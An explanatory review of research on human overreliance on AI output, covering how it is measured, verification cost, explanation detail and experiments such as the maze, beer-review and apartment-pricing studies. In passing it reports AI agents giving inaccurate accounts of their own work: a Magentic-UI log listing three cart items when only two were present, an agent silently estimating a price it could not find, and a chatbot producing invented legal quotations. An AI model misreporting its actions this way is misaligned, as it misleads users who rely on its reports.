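# Verification cost, explanation detail and overreliance on AI output

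## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when that output is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) places the problem in a line of work that includes Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of automation, which contrasted "misuse" of a machine (relying on it too much) with "disuse" (not using it when it would have helped). In experiments, people often don't catch more of a system's mistakes when it shows its reasons, although many designers have hoped they would. One proposed explanation is that added detail helps only when it makes an error easier to find.

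*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a study of Magentic-UI, a program that operates a web browser for its user and logs what it does. Twelve employees of a large technology firm were asked to have the program put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The program's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The log was specific and plausible, and its wording gave no sign of the error, although Magentic-UI also has a panel with a live view of the browser.

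Overreliance in this sense is a behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because people also accept outputs to save time or reduce their workload. Another participant in the Magentic-UI study noticed that the program had left an aquarium's official website while looking up prices, said that this rather defeated the purpose, and went along with it anyway.

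### Four outcomes and one percentage

An output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, leaving right outputs out of the calculation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way in its experiments, where people solved mazes with a simulated AI.

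Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Overreliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Assume for simplicity that the user always finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong output and always ends up wrong after rejecting a right one. The user then finishes with 76 + 8 = 84 right answers out of 100.

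That looks respectable. It beats the AI's own 80%, and if the user alone would also have managed 80%, it counts as complementary performance: a person and an AI together being more accurate than either alone. Yet more than half of the AI's errors got through. Two other invented users of the same AI make the difficulty plainer:

| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final accuracy |
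|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 60% | 5% | 84% |
| User B | 6 of 20 | 70 of 80 | 30% | 12.5% | 84% |
| User C | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Users A and B have the same accuracy, although A accepts twice as many errors. B is preferable when a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection. User C checks nothing and scores only four points lower. The gap in accuracy would shrink further with a better AI. If 95 of the 100 outputs were right, a user who accepted everything would score 95% without catching any errors.

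Accuracy is still the figure that studies report most often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer. Neither rate is much use for judging reliance unless we also know whether the AI was right. If user A agrees with the AI 88% of the time and user B 76%, we can't tell from those rates alone which of them relies on it more sensibly.

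### Agreement by chance, and agreement by coincidence

Some acceptance of wrong outputs happens by accident. Each maze in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues had four possible exits, so a participant who ignored the AI and guessed would still pick its wrong exit 25% of the time, which would count as overreliance. With two options, the figure would be 50%. User A's 60% would therefore be barely above chance on a yes-or-no task but well above it on a four-way one. The lower chance rate was one reason for using mazes, and the variation in chance rates is also a reason not to compare overreliance percentages from different experiments directly. Free-text answers have no obvious chance baseline.

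People can also agree with a wrong AI because they made the same mistake unaided. Suppose that before seeing any AI output, user A had reached the AI's wrong answer in 8 of the 20 cases and the right answer in the other 12. A then keeps the 8 wrong answers and switches to the AI's answer in 4 of the 12. Overreliance is 60% as before, but the AI misled A in only 4 cases.

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, that remove this overlap. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who started out right kept the right answer when the AI was wrong. For user A, that is 8 of 12 cases, or 67%. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who started out wrong switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right.

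Both measures require people to answer once before they see the AI's suggestion and again afterwards. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this sequence. Having to answer first is itself a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision. Someone who asks a chatbot a question doesn't have to answer it first, so these experiments may well understate how much people overrely in ordinary use.

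### Why experimenters match the AI to the person

If an AI is right 95% of the time and participants are right 70% of the time, their best simple policy is to accept everything it says. An explanation that only made people more trusting would then raise their scores, and the experimenter could not distinguish it from one that helped them think. So researchers try to choose tasks that people and the AI do about equally well. In pilot tests for the maze experiments, people got 83.5% of answers right, and Vasconcelos and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 80%. With these accuracies, blind acceptance brings no gain, and complementary performance is possible as long as the person and the AI make different mistakes.

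The match makes the task less realistic, since people often turn to an AI for things they do badly themselves. It also leaves few errors to observe. In the standard version of the maze task, each participant saw 30 test mazes, six of them with a wrong suggestion, so one person's overreliance could take only seven values, from none of the six to all six. Estimates from a handful of participants are therefore rough.

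The four-way table also requires every output to be clearly right or wrong, which outputs outside the laboratory may not be. One Magentic-UI user asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, received five of the six, noticed the gap and judged the result "probably good enough". Under the strict definition that is overreliance, even though it was reasonable to decide that the sixth recipe wasn't worth pursuing. Most experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with one correct answer.

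Everyday use poses a different problem because nobody knows how many wrong outputs users receive. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label the 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and failures, and counted an entry as overreliance only where all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total over the decade to 2025. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected some 1,600 court documents with AI fabrications and similar errors from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Both collections contain only failures that somebody caught and reported. They leave out wrong outputs that users rejected without reporting and those that nobody noticed, so they show that overreliance happens and has consequences,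 but not how often it happens.

### Detail, effort and visibility

Discussions of "transparency" tend to conflate three properties of what an AI system shows its user. Explanation detail is how much of the AI's reasons, evidence or steps the user sees. Verification cost is the time and mental effort a person needs to find out whether the output is right. Error visibility is how easily a person can notice an error in what is shown. A designer can change any of these with little effect on the others, or increase one while reducing another.

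Vasconcelos and colleagues gave some participants the AI's route through a maze in words ("left, up, right, up") and others the same route as a line drawn on the maze. Participants with the written directions had to trace every turn, which takes about as much effort as solving the maze alone, according to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a Stanford HAI article about the experiments.

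Whenever the simulated AI chose a wrong exit, its route ran through a wall. A plain highlighted line crosses the wall, and someone in a hurry may miss the error. The researchers also drew a version in which the line stopped at the wall and another in which it turned blue on the far side. The line that stops shows less of the AI's route than the plain line but makes the error easier to see.

More detail can make checking faster and easier. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool that reopens the web pages behind an AI's answer with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant passages in red. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with the tool and half with an ordinary chat display that gave the answer and its source links. In the trials that ended with a right answer, the average time was 130.4 seconds with the tool and 167.7 seconds with the chat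 display. People also rated the work as less effortful with the tool. With 14 participants, the size of the time saving is uncertain, and faster checking does not establish that people caught more errors.

More detail can also make an answer harder to verify. Before building the tool, Zhang and colleagues went through the complete logs of 96 web tasks carried out by AI systems, and two researchers marked the steps a person would need to verify each answer. The average run had 12.26 steps, of which 3.09 were needed. The rest were page loads, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts. A user with the full log has to find the useful steps without knowing in advance which they are. Zhang and colleagues did not compare people who had such a log with people who had none, so they measured the clutter but not its effect on effort. Still, the nine extra steps seem unlikely to make checking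 quicker.

Some errors are no easier to see in a longer output. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer over a brief written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to the court order as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a law clerk had already found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer told Claude about these errors, relied on it to fix them and filed the result. The Straits Times reports that he didn't review the brief before filing because he believed it was accurate, and that the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000. Legal citations follow a fixed format, so an invented one looks like a real one. As Charlotin pointed out, the only way to know whether a case exists is to look it up. A longer brief would have given the lawyer more to read without making the false quotations easier to spot.

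### Agents and their step displays

Magentic-UI is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searches, file edits and commands. A step trace is the record of actions, results and comments that an agent shows the user. An expanded display shows the steps in full by default, while a collapsed display folds them into a short line or summary that the user can open. Magentic-UI offers both views. It lists each action with a description, often linked to a screenshot, and lets the user fold a group of actions into a summary.

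Suppose a user asks an AI to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. An expanded display might list each step on its own line: opening the aquarium's website, scrolling to the ticket page, failing to find a youth price and estimating one. A collapsed display might show only the line "Compared ticket and pass prices". The user could still find the estimate in the trace with one click, but has no particular reason to look.

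Participants in the study for *ReUseIt* (2025), a system for automating web tasks, wanted layers of this sort, with explanations arranged in a hierarchy and the agent's messages appearing progressively. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that a list detailed enough to contain the errors is too long to read comfortably, while a summary of the process can hide them. In one of their tasks, the aquarium request, the agent estimated a youth price that it could not find in six of twelve completed attempts. Only three of the six participants noticed, even though the full trace was available.

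## Why people skip checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain lapses like the unnoticed youth price without assuming that people are gullible. A person who receives an AI's suggestion can do the task alone, verify the suggestion or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will tend to accept unless another option improves accuracy enough to be worth the work. On this view overreliance is a choice, though often not a conscious one, and it should change when the effort and rewards change.

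Everyday behaviour gives the idea some initial support. Few people use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, and people override a voice assistant that misunderstands them. A general tendency to defer to machines would not explain why they are selective.

The framework comes from research on mental effort. Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people are "satisficers", who put in only as much effort as a satisfactory result requires. Later psychologists and economists treated thinking as a kind of labour. In their account, people weigh the expected benefits of each way of tackling a problem against the time and effort it takes, and choose the one that seems most worthwhile. Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat applied this to computer-based decision aids in 1994. When an aid made one strategy easier, people behaved more in line with that strategy. Vasconcelos and colleagues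 adapted their central principle from that work.

Whether people check an AI's answer depends on how much effort checking takes compared with the alternatives. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in many earlier experiments, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone answering a reading comprehension question had to read a passage, and checking the AI's written argument was no easier. Such an explanation doesn't make the right answer easier to reach, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce overreliance. If the task becomes much harder while the explanation stays equally easy to check, verifying becomes more appealing.

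They derive five predictions:

1. As tasks get harder, explanations reduce overreliance more, compared with showing the AI's answer alone.
2. As explanations take less effort to understand, overreliance falls.
3. As the payment for a correct answer rises, overreliance falls.
4. As tasks get harder, people place a higher value on the AI's explanation.
5. As explanations take less effort to understand, people place a higher value on the AI.

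If researchers inferred a strategy's value only from behaviour, they could call whatever people did the best-value strategy. To avoid this circular argument, Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. Their maze experiments supported most of the predictions.

The second prediction needs some care when applied to tasks other than mazes, because an explanation can be easy to understand but omit the error. For example, a one-line summary of an agent's work may leave out the agent's mistake.

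### When a check is worth its cost

A small calculation shows how detail can backfire. It is an illustration and not part of Vasconcelos and colleagues' framework. Checking an output pays when

p × d × L > c

p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss from a missed error, and c is the time and effort checking takes. Suppose a missed error leads to 30 minutes of rework for the user.

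| | p | d | p × d × L | c | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief display | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Detailed display | 0.2 | 0.95 | 5.7 minutes | 6 minutes | No |
| Brief display, more accurate AI | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.2 minutes | 2 minutes | No |

A user who read the detailed display would catch more errors, but the four extra minutes of reading save only 0.9 minutes of expected rework. A user who has only that display therefore does better to skip the check. With these numbers, the detailed check beats the brief one once a missed error causes more than about 133 minutes of rework.

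As AI systems become more accurate, the time worth spending on each check shrinks in proportion to the error rate. In the last row, where the AI is right 99% of the time, a check with d = 0.8 is worth doing only if it takes less than about 14 seconds.

Over 100 outputs, the less accurate AI makes 20 errors. A user who checks every output with the brief display catches 16 and misses four. The more accurate AI makes only five errors, but its user has no reason to check and misses all five, so one more error goes uncaught. That user still spends less time overall, with 150 minutes of rework compared with 320 minutes of checking and rework for the other user.

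By the usual measure, a user who accepts every AI answer has an overreliance of 100%. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this is the wrong way to judge the user. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, that seems appropriate even if the answer turns out to be wrong. They propose judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by whether its answer was right. This is a fairer test of the user's judgement, but it doesn't count the errors that get through. It also ignores the size of the loss, and an AI that is usually right may still need checking before it makes a large payment.

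The user may bear only part of the loss from an error. Suppose an error in a report wastes 30 minutes of its author's time and another 120 minutes of the time of colleagues who act on it. With the more accurate AI, a two-minute check prevents an average loss of 1.2 minutes for the author and 6 minutes for the whole group, including the author, so the author will skip a check that the group would want. Invented quotations in a court brief likewise waste the time of the judge and the other side, and the fine in the Louisiana case made the lawyer bear some of that loss.

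The inequality assumes that users know p, d and c, but they have to guess them, including how long a check will take before they start it. It also assumes that every output is equally risky, but a user who can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong can check only those. Several other accounts of overreliance address how people make these guesses, or whether they weigh the effort of checking against its benefit at all.

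### Habit, anchoring and signs of competence

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Deliberate thinking takes effort, so people use it sparingly and make most decisions by rules of thumb. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow or reject its advice on that basis, rather than examining each explanation as designers assume they will. To interrupt this habit, they propose cognitive forcing functions, which reduced overreliance in their experiment.

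Slower thinking does not necessarily mean better checking. *Thinking Twice* (2026) draws on a model by Pennycook and colleagues in which a person who senses a conflict may use the extra thought to consider alternatives to their first answer or to justify that answer. Someone who reads an agent's whole trace looking for reasons to agree checks very little, despite the time spent.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, extend dual-process theory with a "System 3", artificial reasoning that happens outside the head. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They argue that people do this not only to save effort but also because a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative, so the doubt that would normally prompt a check never arises. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, whose answers they had secretly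 set to be right or wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of those cases as surrender, but a person who checked the answer and missed the mistake would look the same in the data.

A different explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has already seen. In the classic account by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put this into a formula for yes-or-no decisions:

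odds of "yes" = (evidence)^α × (AI's output)^β × (prior belief)^γ

Each term in brackets is a ratio that is above 1 if it favours "yes" and below 1 if it favours "no". The person answers "yes" when the result exceeds 1. For an unbiased reasoner all three exponents equal 1, while an anchored person has a β above 1. Suppose the evidence favours "no" by three to one, the AI's output favours "yes" by two to one, and the person has no prior leaning. An unbiased person gets 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and rejects the AI's answer. With the same evidence and AI output, a person with β = 2 gets 1/3 × 2² = 4/3 and accepts it.

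People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and others in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. If so, a more detailed explanation could do harm even when nobody reads it, because its length makes it look like careful work.

### Telling the accounts apart

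These accounts agree about much of what happens, so evidence that people accept wrong answers doesn't favour any of them. More specific observations would:

| Observation | Account it would favour |
|---|---|
| Overreliance falls when an error is easier to see, although the answer and the amount of explanation stay the same | Weighing costs and benefits |
| People go on accepting at the same rate after the stakes or the AI's error rate change | Habit |
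| An answer that people know to be random still pulls their own answer towards it | Anchoring |
| An explanation with no useful content makes people accept more | Sign of competence |

Experiments on stakes have had mixed results. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong chatbot answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still accepted more than half. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, which suggests that they were judging the answers better, not just becoming more suspicious. This fits the cost-benefit account, but the feedback also gave participants a better idea of how often the chatbot was wrong, so the experiment changed both L and their estimate of p.

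Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes much further in an experiment without AI, offering students in Nairobi rewards worth more than a month's income. The 1,236 participants worked on tasks that tend to produce four well-known biases, including anchoring. Very high stakes increased response times by 40% but improved performance only slightly or not at all. So people try harder when more is at stake, but this doesn't help much if they don't know where the mistake is. In terms of the inequality, L went up and d stayed low. This counts against any version of the effort account in which people could avoid errors just by caring more.

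The effort of checking also does not easily explain why people with access to an AI so rarely admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about minor visual details in films, using questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know", which takes no more effort than copying the chatbot. In one of the experiments, with 843 participants, people without the chatbot said "I don't know" 32% of the time, and people with access to it did so 2% of the time. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, the figures were 41% and 8%. With those payments, the people with access got only 16% right, so on average they would have earned more by answering "I don't know" to every question.

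They seem to have believed the chatbot. In another of the experiments, with no money at stake, average confidence was 75.9 with access to it and 29.6 without. This suggests a misjudged p more than a reluctance to incur c. Marcoccia and colleagues chose unreliable advice so that following it could not count as sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know how unreliable it was, and experience with better chatbots may have given them good reason to trust it.

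The evidence on competence signals is also unsettled. In the maze experiments, hard-to-read written directions did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had removed features known to affect trust, such as a human-like name for the AI, so an explanation might impress people more in a polished product.

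Time pressure is less useful for separating the accounts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated how much pathology experts' final assessments depended on their own first estimate and on the AI's. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rastogi and colleagues found that people anchored less on an AI's answer when they had more time. Both results fit anchoring, but also a shortage of time for checking. Lieder and colleagues, whose work Rastogi and colleagues build on, had already argued that people stop adjusting early because further thought isn't worth the time. If so, anchoring is itself partly a cost-benefit decision.

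The other accounts overlap with the cost-benefit framework too. Buçinca and colleagues attribute habits to people's aversion to effort, and a rule such as "this tool is usually right" saves the user from deciding each time whether to check. An explanation that looks competent may work by lowering the user's estimate of p. The success of cognitive forcing functions doesn't settle which account is right, because Buçinca and colleagues think they interrupt automatic thinking, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest they make it harder simply to accept the AI's output.

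### What makes an answer checkable

Even people who want to check an AI's answer can only catch an error if what they see allows them to. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Most explanations in the research literature show which features influenced the AI, such as the words in a review that counted most. These describe how the AI reached its answer but usually don't show whether the answer is right.

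Their model case is a maze in which a person must decide whether any route leads to the exit. Finding a route can require a long search, but checking a proposed one only requires following it. Computer science has the same asymmetry in problems such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A colouring may be very hard to find, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. In the maze, the AI searches for a route and the person follows it, solving the maze alone only if the route fails.

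Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. If the person must say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't give the answer, but the shortest routes to all three would. Even in the original maze, the check can only confirm an answer, because a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no valid route exists.

How well an explanation helps a reader check an answer depends less on its form than on how it relates to the question. If an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, it can highlight a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, and the reader can stop there. If it is asked whether a film review is favourable, it can highlight real, relevant praise for the special effects but miss the conclusion that the film was terrible, and so give the wrong answer. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation would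 be enough to verify the answer today, because it depends partly on events that haven't happened.

Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In 24 tasks they did not, and none of those tasks gave clear evidence that explanations had produced complementary performance. Three appeared to, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. All five tasks with verifiable explanations did produce it. This split is almost too clean, given that Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were published and say that verifiability is a matter of degree. Ratings by people who didn't know the outcomes would make it more convincing.

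Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the AI actually reached its answer, matters less than whether the person can check the result. For example, a route through a maze is useful even if the AI found it by some other method. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over time, which matters for anyone who uses the same system every day.

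An explanation of the AI's process can sometimes expose a serious flaw. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld acknowledge such cases but expect them to be uncommon, because an AI often goes wrong for plausible reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis. A doctor who avoids that mistake still has to work out the diagnosis from scratch.

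Their argument is also more about what a check could achieve than whether anyone will make it. In one example, a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, the pair reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. But the person has to check ten suggestions for each correct one, which a gain of two percentage points would hardly justify unless each check took only a moment. The Hawaiian pizza order was easy to verify, but the participant still relied on the log.

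## Experiments in which explanations left overreliance unchanged or raised it

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its suggestions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in all eight such studies they listed, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one, by Lai and colleagues, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI's own accuracy was 87.0%, so just following the AI more often would have raised their scores.

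Bansal and colleagues tested how explanations affect people when simply following the AI wouldn't make them more accurate. They recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Some people judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered four-option logic questions from the American law-school admission test.

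| Task | Items per person | AI accuracy | People alone, in pilot tests | Wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% | 8 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% | 8 |
| Law-school questions | 20 | 65% | 67% | 7 |

The AI was RoBERTa, a language model older than today's chatbots, which the researchers trained further for each task. It chose between the available answers and wrote nothing itself. One group in each task worked without it. The other groups all saw its answer and a percentage showing how confident it was, and differed only in the explanation that came with them:

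- **Confidence only:** no explanation.
- **Top answer explained:** highlights on the words in the review that counted most towards the AI's answer or, for law questions, a short written argument for that answer.
- **Top two explained:** the same, plus highlights or an argument for the AI's second choice.
- **Adaptive:** one answer explained when the AI was confident, and two when it wasn't.
- **Adaptive, expert-written:** the same as adaptive, but with phrases that one of the researchers had picked out of the review by hand.

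A program called LIME, which estimates how much each word influenced a model's answer, chose the highlights in the other review conditions. The researchers found no program that could write sensible arguments about the law questions, so people wrote them all. One researcher condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book to at most two sentences each and wrote equally tidy arguments for the wrong options.

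Each condition had about 100 participants. They earned 5 cents for each correct review, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so participants could not earn a bonus by copying it. For law questions, they earned 30 cents per correct answer, with further bonuses for high scores. After each item, participants learned whether their answer was correct.

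On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score averaged 0.89 accuracy. This was complementary performance, since it beat both the AI alone (0.84) and people alone (0.82). People who also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer averaged 0.88, which was not significantly different (p = .24). Explanations also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on book reviews (p = .22) or law questions.

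### The same score with more errors accepted

A person's overall score can stay the same even when overreliance changes. Suppose an explanation leads someone to accept one more of the AI's 42 right answers about beer reviews and one more of its 8 wrong ones. The person's score doesn't change, but overreliance rises by 12.5 percentage points.

Bansal and colleagues split their results by whether the AI was right. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's top answer raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The drop on beer reviews directly measures overreliance, because a review has only two possible labels and anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong has given the AI's answer. Law questions have four options, so someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, and some of the drop on those questions may not be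 overreliance.

The split is based on eight wrong answers in one task and seven in the other. Bansal and colleagues report significance tests only for overall accuracy. Still, they had seen the same pattern in a pilot study, in which 150 people judged beer reviews with a much simpler AI. It was a logistic regression model, which adds up a weight for each word.

One of the book reviews suggests how highlights can mislead. The AI labelled a negative review as positive, with 62.7% confidence. The review's opening sentence was favourable but its ending was not, and Bansal and colleagues point out that someone who saw only the opening highlighted could easily stop reading there. The highlight helps a reader find a reason to agree with the AI more quickly but doesn't help them find the reason to disagree, so Vasconcelos and colleagues would not expect it to reduce overreliance.

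Participants' own accounts support this. In a sample of 409 written answers about how they had used the AI, 138 people mentioned using its explanations. Only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they had used them to skim the text faster.

For book reviews, explaining the top answer had the opposite effect from the other two tasks. When the AI was wrong, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% compared with confidence alone, a difference of less than half a review per person. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to discount the AI's advice because its errors were obvious. Most people working alone could correctly judge the book reviews that the AI got wrong. One participant wrote that they had stopped following the AI after two wrong answers. About 30% of the participants with book reviews said they mostly ignored it, compared with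 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law questions.

This doesn't fully explain the exception, because the group shown only the AI's confidence saw the same obvious errors and received the same feedback. Perhaps a highlight that plainly missed the point of a review made the error easier to notice. The data can't confirm this, but if so, a poor explanation can sometimes be more useful than a persuasive one.

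The other explanations didn't raise overall accuracy significantly either. Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as Bansal and colleagues had intended. But the AI was still right about 18 of the 25 lower-confidence reviews in each set, so a person who became more suspicious of all 25 would risk rejecting more right answers than wrong ones.

Participants in the pilot had asked for better-written explanations. In the main study, 53% of people who saw expert-chosen phrases with beer reviews rated the explanations useful, compared with 38% of those who saw the program's highlights. For book reviews the figures were 50% and 40%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation on either task. Expert-chosen phrases can strengthen the case for an answer without making the answer more likely to be right, so people's liking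 for an explanation is poor evidence that it helps them.

### What the confidence score had already done

Every group with AI help saw the AI's confidence score, which was a good guide to where its errors were. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the half on which it was less confident, so it was wrong 28% of the time in that half and 4% in the other.

Suppose someone accepts the AI's answers on the 25 reviews where it was more confident and judges the other 25 alone, with the 82% accuracy that unassisted people had on beer reviews overall. They would get 24 right in the first half and 20.5 in the second, or 89% overall, the same as the group that saw the AI's confidence but no explanation. This shows how much people could gain from the confidence score alone. Some participants described a similar rule, such as accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence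 was above 85%. The calculation doesn't prove that people followed such a strategy, and the reviews that made the AI unsure may also have been harder for people.

The experiments therefore tested whether explanations add anything to a good confidence score. No group saw the AI's answer by itself, so the results don't show whether explanations would have been better than nothing. In the beer review task, overreliance rose relative to people who had a confidence score to show them where to be careful. People with explanations had the same score, and about the same share of them mentioned using it, but they may have given it less weight once they had something else to read.

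Many AI products show no confidence score, and a useful one takes some work to produce. RoBERTa's raw scores were a poor guide to its accuracy until the researchers corrected them with separate data. Participants also got feedback after every item, which people rarely get outside an experiment. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may not learn that the advice was wrong until weeks later, if ever.

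Bansal and colleagues chose confidence scores as the baseline because most models can produce them, because in practice they track the chance of an error, and because earlier research had found that showing uncertainty can help people decide. The comparison is reasonable for a designer who already has a reliable score. Without one, the experiments mainly show that highlights and short arguments can push people towards an answer whether or not it is right.

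### A formula in full view

Highlights and short arguments show only parts of how an AI reaches an answer, or none of it if a person wrote them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 people, also on Mechanical Turk, to test whether people catch more errors when they can see the whole process.

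Their AI was a linear regression model simple enough to show in full. It predicted the prices of New York City apartments by multiplying each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adding up the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount. Another used eight. Some participants saw the formula and its numbers (the "clear" model), while others saw only the predicted price (the "black box"). All participants saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same predictions for nearly all of the apartments.

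To test whether people would catch a serious mistake, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, which made the predicted price far too high. Participants saw this price and then gave their own estimate.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't (p = .003). A group with no model gave lower, more sensible estimates than either. The second experiment repeated the test with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case unfamiliarity with New York prices had caused the problem. People who could see the formula again corrected the error less.

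Understanding the model did not make these participants better at deciding when to rely on it. People with the clear two-feature formula were the most accurate at guessing the model's prediction for an apartment before seeing it. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following the model would have improved their estimates.

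Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. One was information overload, because people busy with the formula might not notice that the apartment was strange. The other was anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guesses at the model's prediction while they made their own estimates. People who understood the formula had guessed a high price, and their own estimates might have stayed too close to it.

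In the third experiment, 1,000 participants instead priced all twelve apartments before they knew that a model existed, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, the clear model made no significant difference to how well people corrected the error. Thinking about each apartment first may have helped them notice its oddities, but they also had their own first estimate in front of them instead of a guess about the model's prediction, and this experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

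The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the error, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to depart further from the model's price, and among those who saw it, the clear model no longer made them significantly worse at correcting the error. That supports the overload account, but for the stranger of the two test apartments, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference had a p-value of .10, which is weak evidence that it had disappeared.

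The formula gave readers enough information to work out why the price was wrong, if they looked at the bathroom term and then at the single bedroom. The red message was much shorter and did not explain how the model worked, but it identified the feature of the apartment that mattered.

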